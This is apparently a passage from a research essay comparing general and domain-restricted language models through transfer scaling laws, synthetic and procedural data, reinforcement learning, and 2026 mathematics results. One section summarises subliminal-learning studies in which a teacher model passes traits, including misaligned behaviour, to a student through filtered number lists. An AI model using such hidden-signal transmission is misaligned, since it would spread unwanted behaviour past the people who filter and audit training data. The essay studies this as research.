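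Training a student model only on synthetic textbooks does limit what it knows, but it is a poor test of how much ability a model loses without general text, because the teacher model that wrote the textbooks learned from general text. A strong student shows that general text can be confined to the teacher's training, not that it can be left out altogether.

A fairer test would use a teacher trained only on technical prose. This may be practical, because a rewriting model doesn't have to be very capable. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, a generator with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76), and Kang and colleagues saw no reliable benefit from generators larger than about 8 billion. However, both teams used only generators that had learned from general text.

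### Can a teacher pass on something invisible?

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then fine-tuned a student model, another copy of the original, on the lists. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour passed to students in the same way, and the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

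The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model weights. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. Ability can pass this way too, as when a small student image classifier learned to recognize handwritten digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes.

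A restricted model that starts from its own random weights doesn't meet this condition, so hidden signals are unlikely to explain much of what it learns from synthetic textbooks. The later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens the condition to include base models that are "behaviourally matched". A student trained on hundreds of billions of tokens from one teacher might come to match it closely enough, but these experiments didn't test that.

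The effect also seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models it depended on fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they updated all the weights, as pretraining does. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9% when tested with none, close to its starting rate of 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues ran many of their experiments on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief, Fu and colleagues could not check how that service works.

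### Data that needs no general model

Jiang and colleagues call the output of simple algorithms "procedural data" to distinguish it from text that trained models write. A model trained on procedural data isn't learning indirectly from another model, so a developer who bans general models can still use it.

Training without human data has achieved the most in areas where a program can contain all the rules, as with AlphaZero in Go and AlphaGeometry in olympiad geometry. AlphaProof is a mixed case, because it relied on Gemini, which was trained on human data, to translate its practice problems.

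Elsewhere, program-generated data has mainly served as a warm-up. After training on strings of brackets, Jiang and colleagues' small models found a requested item in a long list 98% of the time, compared with 10% without it. A warm-up also enabled a 124-million-parameter code model to solve a few MBPP problems, while the same model without one solved none in 80 attempts. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* used data from simulated grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data helped later training on ordinary text more than one on 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

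*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), however, found that even when text is scarce, training on it repeatedly is more useful than training on the artificial data tested, and that models gradually lose what they learned from the warm-up. It also notes that the bracket warm-up by Hu and colleagues, which saved a third of the training tokens, lowered the final loss by only about 0.6%.

Programs can also check what a general model writes. The phi-4 team ran its synthetic code against tests and chose answers to its questions by majority vote. Checks like these can remove many of a teacher's mistakes, which may help explain how phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on MATH by 80.4% to 74.6%. But they can't supply missing facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4, though some of that gap may be because Microsoft also trained phi-4 not to make up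 answers.

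## Does the gap between general and restricted models widen with scale?

Whether the gap widens depends on whether technical data grows with the model. General text becomes more valuable when a developer makes the model larger but has a fixed amount of technical data. If the technical data grows too, the advantage of general text shrinks, at least according to a scaling law fitted to small models in 2021. General models lead in research mathematics in 2026, but their developers have spent far more on them than anyone seems to have spent on a restricted model, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from general data.

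### A law for transfer

Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI varied model size and the amount of Python data separately, each across four orders of magnitude, so their experiments are still useful here even though the models are tiny by today's standards. They trained some models on Python alone, others on ordinary text and then Python, and a third group on half text and half code in other programming languages, followed by Python. They trained every model until its loss on unseen Python stopped improving.

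Where Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

*D_T* = *k* × *D_F*^α × *N*^β

Here *D_T* is the effective data transferred and *D_F* is the amount of domain data, both in characters, and *N* is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, *k* is 1.9 × 10⁴, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with a billion parameters and a billion characters of Python, the formula gives a *D_T* of about 2 × 10⁹, so pretraining on text helps as much as another 2 billion characters of Python would. With 100 billion parameters and the same Python, *D_T* rises to about 1.2 × 10¹⁰, or 12 times the Python the developer has. In the experiments, models trained from scratch on a small, fixed amount of Python eventually stopped benefiting from extra parameters, while pretrained models kept improving.

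If the Python also grows to 100 billion characters, *D_T* rises to 2.7 × 10¹⁰, only 27% of the Python. When data and model size grow in proportion, *D_T*/*D_F* scales as *N*^(0.18 + 0.38 − 1) = *N*^−0.44, so each tenfold increase in both cuts the relative value of the text by almost two thirds.

The table applies the formula to some of the cases in earlier sections, assuming four characters per token.

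| Case | Domain data (characters) | Parameters | *D_T* (characters) | *D_T* ÷ domain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean code on GitHub | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 6.4 |
| The same, with a larger model | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 10¹¹ | 9.4 × 10⁹ | 37 |
| Codex | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.08 |
| All open technical prose and code | 6 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹¹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.015 |

These are rough extrapolations, because Lean differs from Python and the largest models in the experiments had only about a billion parameters. Still, the third row is consistent with Codex, where OpenAI saw no improvement from starting with GPT-3. A benefit equivalent to 8% more Python data would hardly show up in a score on 164 problems. The formula suggests that general text adds very little for a developer with plenty of technical data, but that pretraining on data other than formal proofs is essential for one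 who wants a large model for formal proof.

The pretraining data need not be only general text. When half of it was code in other languages, β was still 0.38, so the benefit grew with model size at the same rate. For a model with a billion parameters and a billion characters of Python to train on, pretraining on the mixture was worth about 4 billion characters of Python, compared with 2 billion for text alone. A restricted developer who is short of Lean proofs might get much of the same benefit by pretraining on Python and mathematical prose. But half of the mixture was ordinary text, and the experiments didn't include pretraining on other code alone.

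Web text may already contain some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it is. To check, Hernandez and colleagues mixed in Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If about that much hidden Python had explained the original results, the effective Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, so they concluded that most of the original benefit came from the text rather than from hidden Python.

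### When the law stops working

The formula holds only when domain data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most 10% of the data a model of that size needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss. The last row of the table is probably outside that range, so 1.5% is only a rough estimate.

Pretraining on text hurt the smallest models, those with a million parameters, once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained models didn't catch up with those trained from scratch even when given 10 or 100 times the Python they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification". Their explanation is that training on text can leave the weights in a state that makes new information hard to absorb. However, they used training settings chosen for models that start from random weights, and better settings might have removed the problem.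 Gu and colleagues had the same worry about biomedical models, but there isn't much sign of the problem at larger sizes.

A bigger weakness is that the formula has no term for the amount of general text. The corpus in the experiments held 24 billion characters, or about 6 billion tokens, whereas Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens. The last row of the table implies that those 24 billion characters of text could replace 87 billion characters of Python, which is hard to believe.

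Code Llama shows how far off the formula can be. For a model with 7 billion parameters and Meta's 859 gigabytes of code, the formula predicts a transfer of about 15 billion characters, or 4 billion tokens, but Meta's from-scratch control finished 240 billion tokens behind. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Meta counted tokens processed in an unfinished run, while the formula describes models that have learned all they can from their data. Llama 2 had also trained on a lot of code. But it had trained on more than 300 times as much data as the 2021 models, so today's general pretraining may well transfer more than the formula suggests.

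### What more text can't supply

The obvious next step is to vary the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 snapshots of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from different points in its training on the Pile, a mixed corpus. He fine-tuned each snapshot on very small samples from five sources and fitted the resulting losses with

*L* = (*A* × *p*^−α + *G*) × *f*^−β + *E*,

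where *p* is the number of pretraining steps and *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data. The exponents are not the same as those in the 2021 law. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data.

As pretraining continues, the term with *p* shrinks towards zero, leaving *G*, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. *G* determines how much loss is left for domain data to remove, no matter how long the model trains on the original corpus. When the gap is small, pretraining alone can achieve most of the reduction in loss.

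The last column below works out the pretraining term at the final snapshot, after 143,000 steps.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap (*G*) | What further pretraining could still remove |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.57 | 0.05 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| New mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The formula multiplies both columns by *f*^−β, so the actual effects on the loss are smaller. In every case, the model had already gained most of what it could from the Pile, and only domain data would have helped much more. This shows a limit to how much general text can help with a specialist subject, though the model was fairly small.

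The Pile includes academic papers, so the small gap for mathematics papers shows only that a broad corpus with papers in it prepares a model for new mathematics papers. It doesn't show what the web pages and novels contributed. Barnett was surprised that the gap for the genome was so small, and thinks it was because there was little for the model to learn. The estimated *E* for the genome was 2.68, the highest of the five.

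Barnett didn't vary model size. He speculates that the gap shrinks as models grow, which would fit the 2021 finding that larger models transfer more. If he is right, general text becomes more useful with scale in subjects where data is scarce. His experiments used at most about 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data, so they are weak evidence about subjects where a developer has billions of tokens.

### Could reinforcement learning close the gap?

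Hassid and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would shrink or widen the gap between their pretrained and from-scratch models. A study of chess gives some reason to expect that the gap wouldn't shrink.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. These models are very strictly restricted, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, all for chess. When they reason before a move, they write out possible continuations of the game instead of English. After pretraining, they were trained on worked puzzles, then on further puzzles with reinforcement learning that gave a reward only if every move was correct.

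Shen and colleagues found that a model's score after reinforcement learning followed

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀),

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens, *C* is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and *C*₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function *f* gives the score at that reference amount, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. A lower pretraining loss meant a higher score afterwards, and the ranking became more reliable with more reinforcement learning. The rank correlation strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99. Models with more pretraining tokens also improved faster.

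So a head start in pretraining survived reinforcement learning and probably grew. If general text gives a model a head start on technical problems, that advantage may also survive and grow. But all the extra pretraining in this study was on chess, so the results don't show whether a token of ordinary prose would have the same effect as a token from the domain, or whether a general model and a restricted model with the same loss would end up equally good.

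The team repeated the test in mathematics with a single model of one billion parameters. The training data was 70% mathematical web pages from Nemotron-CC-Math and 30% text from a broader collection. Snapshots taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens showed the same pattern as in chess. This test doesn't compare general and restricted training either, because it used only one data mixture, but it suggests that the pattern isn't specific to chess.

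More encouragingly for restricted models, the best share of the budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose as the total budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A developer who has run out of technical text but still has money would therefore want to move some of that money to reinforcement learning anyway, provided there are enough problems with checkable answers.

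Pretraining still received most of the budget, and it mattered more when a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle. Reinforcement learning made a correct first answer more likely but barely increased the share of puzzles that the larger models could solve at all. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, and sometimes made the model more confident in a wrong move.

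### Who leads in 2026?

No restricted model has done anything comparable to OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

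The closest rivals to OpenAI's models in mathematics are also general models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, and that Google has also announced advances.

Well-known specialist coding models tend to start from general models, as Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder did. General models are also good at writing formal proofs in code. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) reports that after an internal OpenAI model solved the problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published results on related problems at about the same time. They had worked extensively with Claude and with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

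Results in biology are more mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 predicts unfamiliar protein sequences better than the open protein models Tu tested, but specialist systems still lead at predicting protein structure.

### What kind of model wrote the manuscripts?

The October release is good evidence for general models only if a general model wrote it, which OpenAI doesn't explicitly say. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits "an internal frontier model" without describing its training. That phrase links to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), so the model is presumably the one that solved that problem a month earlier.

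OpenAI was more explicit about an earlier result. In May, one of its models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

Outsiders can't check such descriptions. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* points out that OpenAI could have fine-tuned or otherwise specialized its internal model and still used the same name for it. This is a fair complaint, but the essay also mentions that the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5, a public general model, to rediscover the result, so specialization doesn't seem to have been necessary.

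Another set of results has a clearer origin. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main results had not advanced for at least ten years. OpenAI says the solutions came from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September.

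The October model is therefore very likely general too. OpenAI is preparing to release it and plans to keep testing its internal models on other sciences as well as mathematics. But "general" here means that the model started with broad training. OpenAI may also have given it an enormous amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which case the lead comes partly from specialization.

A general model with heavy mathematical training is still not a restricted model, because it keeps whatever it learned from general text. The manuscripts can't show whether it needed any of that.

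The unit-distance proof is a small piece of evidence on this question. Erdős's conjecture was about geometry, and many mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. The model found better ones using algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers. OpenAI notes that experts in that field already knew the tools but hadn't expected them to matter for points in a plane. Breadth clearly helped here, but it was breadth within mathematics, and a model trained on papers from every field of mathematics would also have it.

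### Breadth or budget?

A company can sell the same general model to programmers, lawyers and students, which makes it easier to justify an enormous training run. A model trained only on mathematics and science has fewer customers. General models would therefore attract more investment even if general text added nothing to their technical ability.

By the rough estimate given earlier, a leading general model may now take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. ESM3 took about 10²⁴, the larger Evo 2 model took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ by the usual estimate, and AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took perhaps 6.5 × 10²⁴. The figure for the general model is almost 300 times that for Evo 2, and more than 50 times that for the largest restricted model that the open supply of technical data would comfortably support.

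If loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, as in an earlier example, fifty times the computation would lower the loss by about 18%. Most changes to training data in this field have much smaller effects. Baek and colleagues, for instance, lowered the loss by 0.8% to 2% by introducing domain text earlier. A fiftyfold difference in computation could therefore explain much of the general models' lead, even if breadth contributed nothing.

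The training budget depends partly on the data restriction, though. A restricted developer with the same money would run out of technical text, while its rivals could continue training on fresh general text. At the largest scale, that extra text may help a lot, even if each token improves mathematics only slightly.

The gap could also widen because general developers' budgets grow faster. If a general developer's budget grows fourfold each year and a restricted developer's only doubles, the general model pulls further ahead whatever data the two are trained on. That matters for Hubinger's question about whether a safer method can compete, but it is separate from what models learn from general text.

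Comparisons between models of different sizes don't settle whether the gap widens with scale. The gap that Hassid and colleagues measured narrowed at the largest size, but their pretrained models had used far more computation at every size. Luo and colleagues found that text helped only small models, but they tested only code prediction.

A better test would be to train two series of models at, say, five sizes. Both series would use the same technical data and computation, but one would spend part of its training budget on general text while the other repeated the technical data. The results would show whether the gap between the two series widens or narrows as the models get larger. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for mathematics or science. It needn't be prohibitively expensive, since Marin's forecast shows that small runs can predict the loss of a much larger one, but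 which series performs better could still change at untested sizes.

### The case for specialists

A specialist model can be useful without matching the best general model on every problem. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 3 billion parameters costs roughly a hundredth as much to run as one with 300 billion. If the specialist is nearly as good in its own field, most users would choose it because it is cheaper. The specialist can also make many more attempts at a problem for the same money.

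Whether extra attempts help depends on the problem. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried. A specialist that cost a tenth as much per attempt could make ten attempts per problem for the same money. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, its chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, about the same as OpenAI's model. But this assumes that the specialist has the same small chance on every problem and that its attempts are independent. A weaker model is more likely to have no chance on most research problems, and extra attempts on those would not help.

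General models are also cheap for this kind of work. The average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The tokens needed to find solutions to the ten August problems would have cost about $2,000 in total. Few people working on a decades-old problem would accept a weaker model to save part of a few hundred dollars.

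Running cost matters much more when there are billions of small questions. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can change to any of three others, so there are about 9 billion possible single-letter mutations. Checking them all at a tenth of a cent each would cost about $9 million. A small sequence model that compares two probabilities is far better suited to this than a general model that writes several pages about each mutation. The same applies to searching large collections of molecules for possible drugs.

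The case for specialist models is also the stronger one where domain data is abundant. Under the 2021 law, general text then helps very little, and it could do harm through ossification. Protein and genome sequences are the clearest examples, since databases already hold billions of them and laboratories keep adding more.

Abundant data doesn't guarantee that specialist models stay ahead, because a general developer can train on the same sequences, as Anthropic apparently did for Fable 5.2. A protein model as large as Fable might still outperform it, and a developer with enough sequences and money could test this.
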